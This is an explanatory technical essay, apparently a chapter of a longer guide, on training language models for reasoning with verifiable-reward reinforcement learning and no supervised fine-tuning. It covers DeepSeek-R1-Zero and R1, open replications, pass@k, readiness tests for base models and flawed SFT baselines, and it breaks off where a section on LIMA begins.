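R1-Zero was far better than V3 at problems with a definite answer but far worse as an assistant. It even scored 12 points below the base model on IF-Eval, so the training had damaged an ability that the reward did nothing to preserve. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. On another set of maths problems, grouped by difficulty, accuracy improved most in the hardest group, from about 55% to 90%.

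The answers also became much longer. Guo and colleagues plot a steady rise in length as the model used hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem, check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek highlights one answer in which the model breaks off to write that it has had an "aha moment", then restarts the calculation.

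Some of this growth has a simpler explanation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spikes in the use of "wait" came at about the same time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also identifies a bias in GRPO that may make incorrect answers progressively longer. A longer answer can contain more reasoning, but length alone is poor evidence of it.

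R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. Guo and colleagues suspect that the mixing came from the pre-training text, which was mostly in those two languages. After the reasoning, the model usually gave a result with no explanation. None of this affected the reward, because the program checked the final answer and not how clearly the solution was written. The training questions covered only reasoning, so the model also remained weak at writing and open-ended questions.

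### How DeepSeek turned the method into an assistant

To make DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and brought SFT back. The first stage was a cold start on thousands of examples, most of which began as answers from R1-Zero, which had skipped SFT. DeepSeek kept correct, readable answers, and human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style. A language model used these as a pattern for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it added this stage mainly for the product, because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud.

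Reinforcement learning on reasoning followed, with an additional reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same, and programming performance got slightly worse.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate data for a larger round of SFT. It sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples, some reused from V3's SFT data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on this collection instead of continuing from the earlier model's weights, so the new model learned the reasoning skill from the examples.

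The last stage combined checkable questions with general requests. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and it scored only the final summary of each response. For harmlessness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When the helpfulness reward was used for longer, it kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

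DeepSeek tested the model after every stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
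| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on instruction following but 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower AIME score to the small number of cold-start examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of the 19 points but barely improved instruction following. The largest gain in code editing came from the second round of SFT, which included software-engineering examples, and the largest gain in chat quality came from the final stage.

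R1 never matched R1-Zero on graduate-level science or the Chinese olympiad. The tests are small, but the olympiad gap of more than 9 points suggests that including SFT hurt R1's reasoning while helping elsewhere. A developer who only wanted correct answers to checkable problems could reasonably have preferred R1-Zero for some of them. R1 was better at nearly everything else, and its training used 41,000 processor-hours, plus 5,000 for making SFT data, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero.

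### Open replications

DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, but outsiders couldn't repeat the run without the data, and few had the hardware. Several groups tried the method on smaller base models.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, started reinforcement learning from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. In their main runs, they trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. They chose PPO over GRPO, dropped the KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. The model generated 64 answers to each problem. After 1,100 steps, they trained the 32B model for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that it had solved in fewer than four of 64 attempts.

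DeepSeek had also tried zero RL on the 32B base model and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Hu and colleagues report higher scores on all three after a tenth as many training steps. But they generated 8,192 answers per step and DeepSeek generated 512, so a tenth of the steps doesn't mean a tenth of the computation.

The replications relied heavily on Qwen, whose base models already follow instructions well. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ten base models from several families. Each run used roughly 8,000 problems from two public collections, GSM8K and MATH, with difficulty matched to the model. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0.

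| Base model | Average over six maths tests, before → after | AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
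| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model's average score rose, so the method isn't limited to Qwen or to very large models. The weaker models learned much less, though. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on the school problems in GSM8K but made no progress on AIME. Mistral 7B's answers also grew longer, but Zeng and colleagues found that the added text was incoherent and mixed several languages. The 24B Mistral model changed more convincingly. Checking and backtracking were nearly absent from its answers at the start but appeared in about half of them by the end.

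Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the base model on conventional SFT data before reinforcement learning. This cold start raised the model's score quickly, but after reinforcement learning the model was worse than one trained directly from the base. They conclude that imitation had narrowed what the model would try. DeepSeek's cold start instead used long answers that had originated in reinforcement learning, and the finished R1 still scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The harm may therefore depend more on the examples than on SFT itself.

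The OLMo 3 release also includes RL-Zero models, which the Allen Institute trained with verifiable rewards directly from its 7B base model. These models are particularly useful because outsiders can inspect the base model's pre-training text. DeepSeek and Alibaba published the weights of their base models but not the training text.

Even when zero RL worked, it was not always the best choice. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32B Qwen base on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy reached 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for zero RL. A small developer with access to a stronger model's answers would do better to fine-tune on them. Zero RL also doesn't improve every base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at it with a 7B and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

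### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied the method to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Neither had been through SFT. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 and the larger one scored 89.1%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. The larger model also took fewer steps, about 3,600 against 5,200, and scored 84.2% on AIME 2026.

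The next stage was SFT, which Tang and colleagues call self-distillation. They took the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the result. AIME 2026 accuracy rose to 88.1%, and more reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. They list GPT-5.5 at 98.3%. The complete Ring pipeline therefore includes SFT, although its first stage does without it. The SFT examples came from the model's own answers rather than from people or a stronger model.

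Without SFT, the 104B model had to learn from the reward when to stop. In one test, the format reward at first required only tags around the reasoning. The model continued with garbled text after answering and never stopped, so its responses grew rapidly with no gain in reward. Giving credit only to responses that closed all their tags and then ended fixed the problem.

Scale may also reduce the readability problem. Tang and colleagues needed a special reward to get orderly, self-checking answers from the 104B model, but the larger model began numbering its steps without that reward. Another language model rated the larger model's reasoning as easier to follow than that of four strong competitors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't replace evaluation by human readers.

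Training the 104B Ring model without a KL penalty ended in collapse, but Hu and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero stably without one. Tang and colleagues trained Ring on answers from slightly outdated policies, and small numerical differences between their generating and training programs grew over time. Hu and colleagues updated the policy once per batch of fresh answers. In the Ring runs, the penalty may have been compensating for conditions that Hu and colleagues' set-up avoided.

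### Was supervised fine-tuning really skipped?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without an SFT stage, but the prompt template and the pre-training text may each have had some of the same effects as SFT.

The template casts the model as an assistant and sets the order of reasoning and answer, which is part of what SFT would otherwise teach. Hu and colleagues used a similar prompt that ends with the start of the reasoning section. Even before reinforcement learning, the base model followed the format with high probability, and training quickly made this universal, so they could leave out the format reward. Zeng and colleagues found that complicated prompts made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly, so they gave some of these models simpler prompts.

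A prompt of a few lines can't supply mathematical skill, so the skill had to come from pre-training or from the reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek says V3-Base was trained only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. But it also reports that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the training text included a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model had been trained on many examples of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Zeng and colleagues likewise trace Qwen2.5's early skill at following instructions to extensive synthetic data in its pre-training. OLMo 3's mid-training data openly included instructions with answers and worked-out reasoning.

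One DeepSeek experiment limits this explanation. DeepSeek applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024. OpenAI's o1, the first of the models known for long reasoning, came out a month later, so the base model could not have copied such reasoning from o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which didn't exist when the base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Long reasoning can therefore develop without examples from a reasoning model, though ordinary worked solutions, which are plentiful in mathematical text, may still have helped.

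V3-Base's pre-training text runs to July 2024, so it could have included AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. The finished R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems it was given, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 set, so memorisation probably explains little of the result.

The evidence suggests that a strong base model with a short prompt can learn to solve checkable problems without a separate SFT stage. Its pre-training text was already full of examples of good answers, so the evidence doesn't show that it could learn without any.

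### What a checker cannot judge

These runs also left out human preferences. A program can confirm that an answer is 12, or that code passes its tests, but it can't check whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old. Guo and colleagues report that they had no reliable reward for tasks of that kind. For these, they used human annotation to create supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They call both SFT and reinforcement learning indispensable to their pipeline.

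R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, against 70.0 for V3, so little of its skill on checkable problems carried over to open-ended requests. R1 reached 87.6 only after SFT on general data and training on helpfulness judgements, most of which came from another language model. Zero RL is therefore weak evidence on whether a developer can skip SFT for a general assistant. The closest evidence is still the earlier work with human preferences, in which Anthropic and DeepMind started from prompted or distilled models.

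## How can one tell whether a base model is ready for reinforcement learning?

Developers would like to predict from a base model's own answers whether reinforcement learning will improve it, because sampling a few thousand answers takes far less compute than a training run. In Zeng and colleagues' zero-RL runs, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both started close to zero on AIME 2024, but only Qwen improved. Before training, Qwen had been well ahead of Llama on easier tests.

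### Coverage and pass@k

For tasks that a program can check, developers usually estimate coverage by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. The developer samples n answers, counts the c correct ones and estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

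where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate for pass@5 is 78%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this formula with up to 1,024 answers per problem. The result is then averaged over all the problems in a test.

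GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learns which answers are correct only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers to the same question. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step, with a group of 16 answers for each. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

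| Success rate on each question | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Expected number of such groups among 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 50% | more than 99.9% | 32 |
| 20% | 97% | 31 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |

Questions that are too easy waste as much computation as questions that are too hard. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of steps would contain no useful group, and most of the others only one.

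An average success rate can hide this problem. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each question, while another always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 20%. The first has a pass@16 of 97%, and GRPO can learn from its many groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The second has no such groups, and its pass@16 is still 20%.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing. To account for this in mathematics, Yue and colleagues removed easily guessed AIME problems and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. Qwen2.5 7B produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

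### Coverage and the pre-training loss

A developer might expect the model with the lowest pre-training loss to be the best starting point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why this can be wrong. They compare a model π̂ with a distribution π of good answers, using what they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from π

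The coverage profile is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is good despite the name. Suppose 90% of good answers to a problem use algebra and 10% use a diagram, but the model produces algebraic answers with probability 0.3 and diagram answers with probability 0.0001. The algebraic answers are then 3 times too rare and the diagram answers 1,000 times too rare. With N at 100, the coverage profile is 0.1, because only the diagram answers count.

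The theory concerns Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that with about N samples, this method falls short of the good distribution by Cov_N, up to a constant factor.

Unlike coverage, the pre-training loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the text. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio over all the text, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. If a simple model gives zero probability to one text in 1,000 because it never saw that kind of text, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the texts. The KL divergence for a whole answer also tends to grow with the answer's length, while coverage need not get worse. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence kept improving during training even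 when coverage deteriorated, and that coverage better predicted pass@k at large k.

Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than it improves the loss. This helps explain why pre-training prepares a model for later stages. But the result assumes that the pre-training data already contains good answers to the task with reasonable frequency. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The coverage profile can't normally be computed, because nobody knows the probabilities in the distribution of good answers, so developers have to rely on pass@k instead.

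### How early in pre-training a model is ready

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested readiness by applying reinforcement learning at many points in one pre-training run. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 2.5 times what a common rule of thumb recommends for its size. From each saved version, or checkpoint, they ran GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. The training problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a public collection modelled on the school problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while GRPO used only the final answers, with a little credit for correct formatting.

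The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. Direct reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% without any examples. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and it beat SFT alone on pass@1.

Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. This problem had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. The 18% comes from a successful run. In a failed run from the same checkpoint, the training reward rose almost identically, but the reward on held-out problems got no higher than 10%, all of it from the credit for formatting, and pass@32 fell. Because both runs started from the same checkpoint, no measurement of it could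 have predicted which one would fail, so testing an early checkpoint requires trials with several seeds.

Parity with the full pipeline also depended on the SFT data. When Bansal and colleagues used all available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1, and SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32. A developer with many good solutions to each problem therefore has more reason to keep SFT.

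On MATH, direct reinforcement learning improved the checkpoints, but they scored lower than those given SFT followed by reinforcement learning throughout pre-training. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, pre-training a new model from scratch for each. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning brought direct reinforcement learning level with SFT alone and narrowed its gap with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller model before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it.

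The comparison suggests that relevant data matters more than model size, though the new data also increased the total amount of text by a fifth. Some of the new data was conversational solutions to MATH-style problems, similar to what SFT would have supplied. The original mix was already about 20% mathematics and included FLAN, the collection of language tasks with instructions that OpenAI had used for one of its SFT comparisons. A model trained on ordinary web text would probably need far more than 4 billion tokens to reach the same point.

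Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also tended to have a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the base model's pass@k to test whether training will succeed, since measuring it takes little compute. Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that starts higher would finish higher even if training improved every model equally. The 4-billion-parameter model started higher but didn't gain more, so base pass@k probably predicts the final score better than it predicts the improvement. Developers should measure base pass@k on problems that they won't use for the final evaluation.

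Sampling more answers per question did not make up for a weak start. On a finished 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, groups of 5 and 64 answers led to similar final scores, and the smaller groups needed less computation, especially on hard problems. Part of the reason is that larger groups are more likely to contain a correct answer, but the same number of answers forms fewer groups. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 answers yield about ten groups with both right and wrong answers if each group has 5, but only about seven if each has 64.

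When the base model was ready, skipping SFT also helped preserve its performance outside mathematics. On six non-mathematical tests, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

### Why Qwen and Llama responded differently

Base models differ in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared six of them on 500 MATH questions, using another language model to classify each response as one or the other. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, which suggests that it was close to a pure base model.

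The choice of prompt could greatly change how capable a Qwen maths model appeared. The table gives its average score on five maths tests before any reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's maths template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

A developer who tried only R1-Zero's template would conclude that the 7B model couldn't do mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that Alibaba had pre-trained these models on questions followed directly by answers, which made a bare question the most familiar prompt. If so, the models had already gone through something like SFT during pre-training, and their success with zero RL is weaker evidence about ordinary base models. The paper also reports that a badly matched template can destroy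 reasoning ability at the start of training, and reinforcement learning then has to rebuild it.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked instead at how the models reason. They trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

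The researchers counted four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, dividing a problem into smaller ones, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which still seldom abandoned a failing approach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in some successful answers.

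To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, reinforcement learning brought Llama to Qwen's level or above. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well. Examples with empty reasoning, or with reasoning replaced by meaningless filler of the same length, did not help, and Llama remained at about 30% to 35%. Further pre-training on mathematical web text selected and adapted to show the habits also brought Llama to Qwen's level, so the difference was not due to Llama's design.

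This is good evidence that initial accuracy alone can mislead, since two models with similar scores responded very differently to reinforcement learning. These habits may not matter as much on other tasks or in other models, because Countdown rewards trying combinations and giving up on bad ones, and the experiment covered only two small models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions were not necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection. A developer can reasonably look for checking and backtracking in sampled answers, but counting words such as "wait" is not enough.

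### Does reinforcement learning add ability or make existing answers likelier?

If reinforcement learning can only make existing good answers more frequent, the base model's coverage (the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts) limits what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues argue that current training with verifiable rewards works this way. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when k was small, but as k rose to the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a collection of scientific maths problems, the 32B Qwen base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

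They also followed one run on Qwen2.5 7B, using problems from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy (pass@1) on new problems and barely reduced coverage (pass@256). The next 300 steps raised accuracy on new problems by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing, which looks like overfitting. A shorter run would have kept most of the accuracy gain with little loss of coverage.

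On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the version Zeng and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen maths model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its answers had a higher pass@k than its base model across the whole range of k, so training on a stronger model's answers can help a model solve additional problems, which reinforcement learning did not do here.

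Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same problems, so reinforcement learning only refined them. They conclude that the narrowing reported in earlier work arises only after SFT.

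That conclusion doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' maths results, which came from applying RL to base models without SFT. Qwen's pre-training on questions and answers might account for some of the narrowing, but the same pattern appeared with Llama 3.1 8B. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32 samples, while Yue and colleagues went to 128 or more.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.1% to 5% and lowers it on another from 0.5% to 0.001%. On average, the model's chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts (pass@32) rises from 9% to 40%, but its chance within 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) falls from 82% to 51%. The starting models also differed greatly in strength. Qwen2.5 7B could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, whereas Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints had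 much more room to improve.

Neither study settles what longer or better-designed training could do. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might produce solutions outside the base model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when the training problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum.

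For most users, the practical value of reinforcement learning does not depend on whether it teaches the model new solutions. A model that gives a correct answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Raising pass@1 from 10% to 25% is an improvement even if the model gains no new solutions. The question matters more to a developer choosing a base model, because it is risky to rely on reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems it can't already solve.

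### Weak SFT baselines

A comparison that favours skipping or replacing SFT is reliable only if its SFT baseline was trained properly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software errors had weakened this baseline in several papers. Those papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage, and reported that their methods beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

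The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs often process a batch in pieces and add up the resulting changes before updating the model. With one memory-saving setting, DeepSpeed used only the first piece. Another error, in the OpenRLHF framework, gave each piece equal weight when averaging the loss, regardless of how many answer tokens it contained. If one piece has 10 answer tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but OpenRLHF computed 1.5. Correcting both errors raised the average score of a Qwen2.5-Math 7B model after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0.

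| Average on maths tests | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The two columns use slightly different sets of tests. SFT mattered far more for Llama than for Qwen, because Llama had seen less mathematics in pre-training. After SFT, Llama answered correctly about 60% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning. With the two mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues re-ran, it started near zero and never exceeded 30%. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama couldn't follow Qwen's full prompt, but it followed it easily after SFT that worked properly.

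These experiments don't include reinforcement learning directly from a base model (zero RL), so they can't show that zero RL is worse. Zeng and colleagues' zero RL results allow a rough comparison on AIME 2024. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.2% with zero RL and 16.5% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, while Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 24.0% and 40.4%, respectively. However, the training data differed, and the SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so SFT also brought in a stronger model's solutions.

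The DeepSpeed error can't explain Bansal and colleagues' results, because they ran SFT in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. Their baseline was weaker because they deliberately used one solution per problem, and they also report results with more solutions per problem.

### When a cold start helps and when it hurts

Most successful zero RL has involved mathematics, where base models have seen many worked solutions. Yue and colleagues note that open projects in programming and visual reasoning usually start from instruction-tuned models, because starting from a base model is less stable and less effective.

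The case for a cold start is strongest when the model must use a format it has never seen. Suppose a valid database query needs four special markers in the right places, and the base model gives each one a probability of 1%. The model would write a valid query about once in 100 million attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost never have one to reward.

Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a format of this kind in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*. Their system, KBevo, reads documents, stores facts in a database and then queries the database to answer questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 6,000 demonstrations from Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning with GRPO, which raised the average score on four question-answering tests from 36.2 to 41.3 for the 1.7B model and from 36.8 to 46.6 for the 4B model. Because the models had already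 been fine-tuned, these gains do not show how well reinforcement learning would have worked alone.

A prompt can sometimes do the same job. Noonan and colleagues compared KBevo with Search-R1, a method that trains a model to search ordinary text. With the original prompt, the Qwen3 models often wrote long chains of reasoning without searching. Adding one example of a search to the prompt got them to use the expected format, and the 4B model went on to average 49.0, slightly above KBevo. One example may have been enough because searching text is a more familiar task than filling and querying a new kind of database.

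Another option is to start from a model that has already been through SFT. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, a search agent built on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. At each step, the agent can search, record facts from the results or give its answer, and training penalises badly formatted actions. Training also rewards the intermediate steps that led to a fact if runs that found that fact succeed more often than the group as a whole. This gives a finer signal than one score at the end, but this method can separate useful facts from useless ones only if some runs reach a correct answer.

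A cold start can also damage a model that was ready without one. Gandhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen on Countdown examples with empty reasoning stopped it from exploring the habits that had made it successful. Zeng and colleagues found that conventional SFT examples similarly narrowed what a model would try in mathematics. Cold-start examples therefore need to show the kind of reasoning the model will have to use, not just correct final answers.

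### A practical test

A developer can test a base model by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred representative problems, using the temperature and length limit planned for training. Trying several prompts, including the bare question, helps because the wrong template can make a capable model look useless. The developer then checks whether the answers have the right form and end properly, and whether answers to the same question differ in quality.

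| What the samples show | What to try |
|---|---|
| The model continues the text or breaks the format | Another template, an example in the prompt, or a short cold start |
| Answers have the right form but are nearly all wrong | Easier problems, more pre-training on relevant text, or SFT on a stronger model's answers |
| Answers to the same question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong | A trial run of reinforcement learning |
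| Answers are nearly all right | Harder problems |

The share of questions that a base model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others is a better indicator of its readiness for reinforcement learning than its average accuracy. Developers should measure this share by correctness alone, because formatting can earn rewards even when every answer is wrong.

Small samples can make a model look less capable than it is. A model with a 17% success rate on a question still has about a 5% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong. If all 256 answers are wrong, the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. Sampling that many answers is worthwhile for a few important types of question. The developer should also read some of the correct answers to see whether the reasoning supports them and whether the model ever checks its work or changes its approach.

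When no program can check the model's answers, people can compare several of its answers to the same request. If they have no consistent preference because all the answers are bad, the developer should try a better prompt or some SFT before collecting more comparisons.

Even a good result justifies only a short trial. Bansal and colleagues had one run fail and another succeed from the same checkpoint, with nearly the same training reward. A trial should therefore use several seeds and track accuracy on held-out problems. Measuring pass@k at large k would also show whether the model is losing the ability to solve problems it once could.

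## Can RLHF be skipped, leaving fine-tuning or a prompt to do the work?

RLHF requires a developer to collect comparisons, train a reward model and run a reinforcement-learning algorithm with many settings to tune. If the base model already answers well, the developer may prefer to stop after SFT, or to skip SFT too and write a good prompt. OpenAI's results suggest that skipping RLHF makes answers worse, since contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with SFT alone in 73% of comparisons. Better examples, better prompts and better ways of sampling have each narrowed the gap on some tasks since then.

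### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case for stopping after SFT. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from a research collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, in the tone of a helpful assistant.

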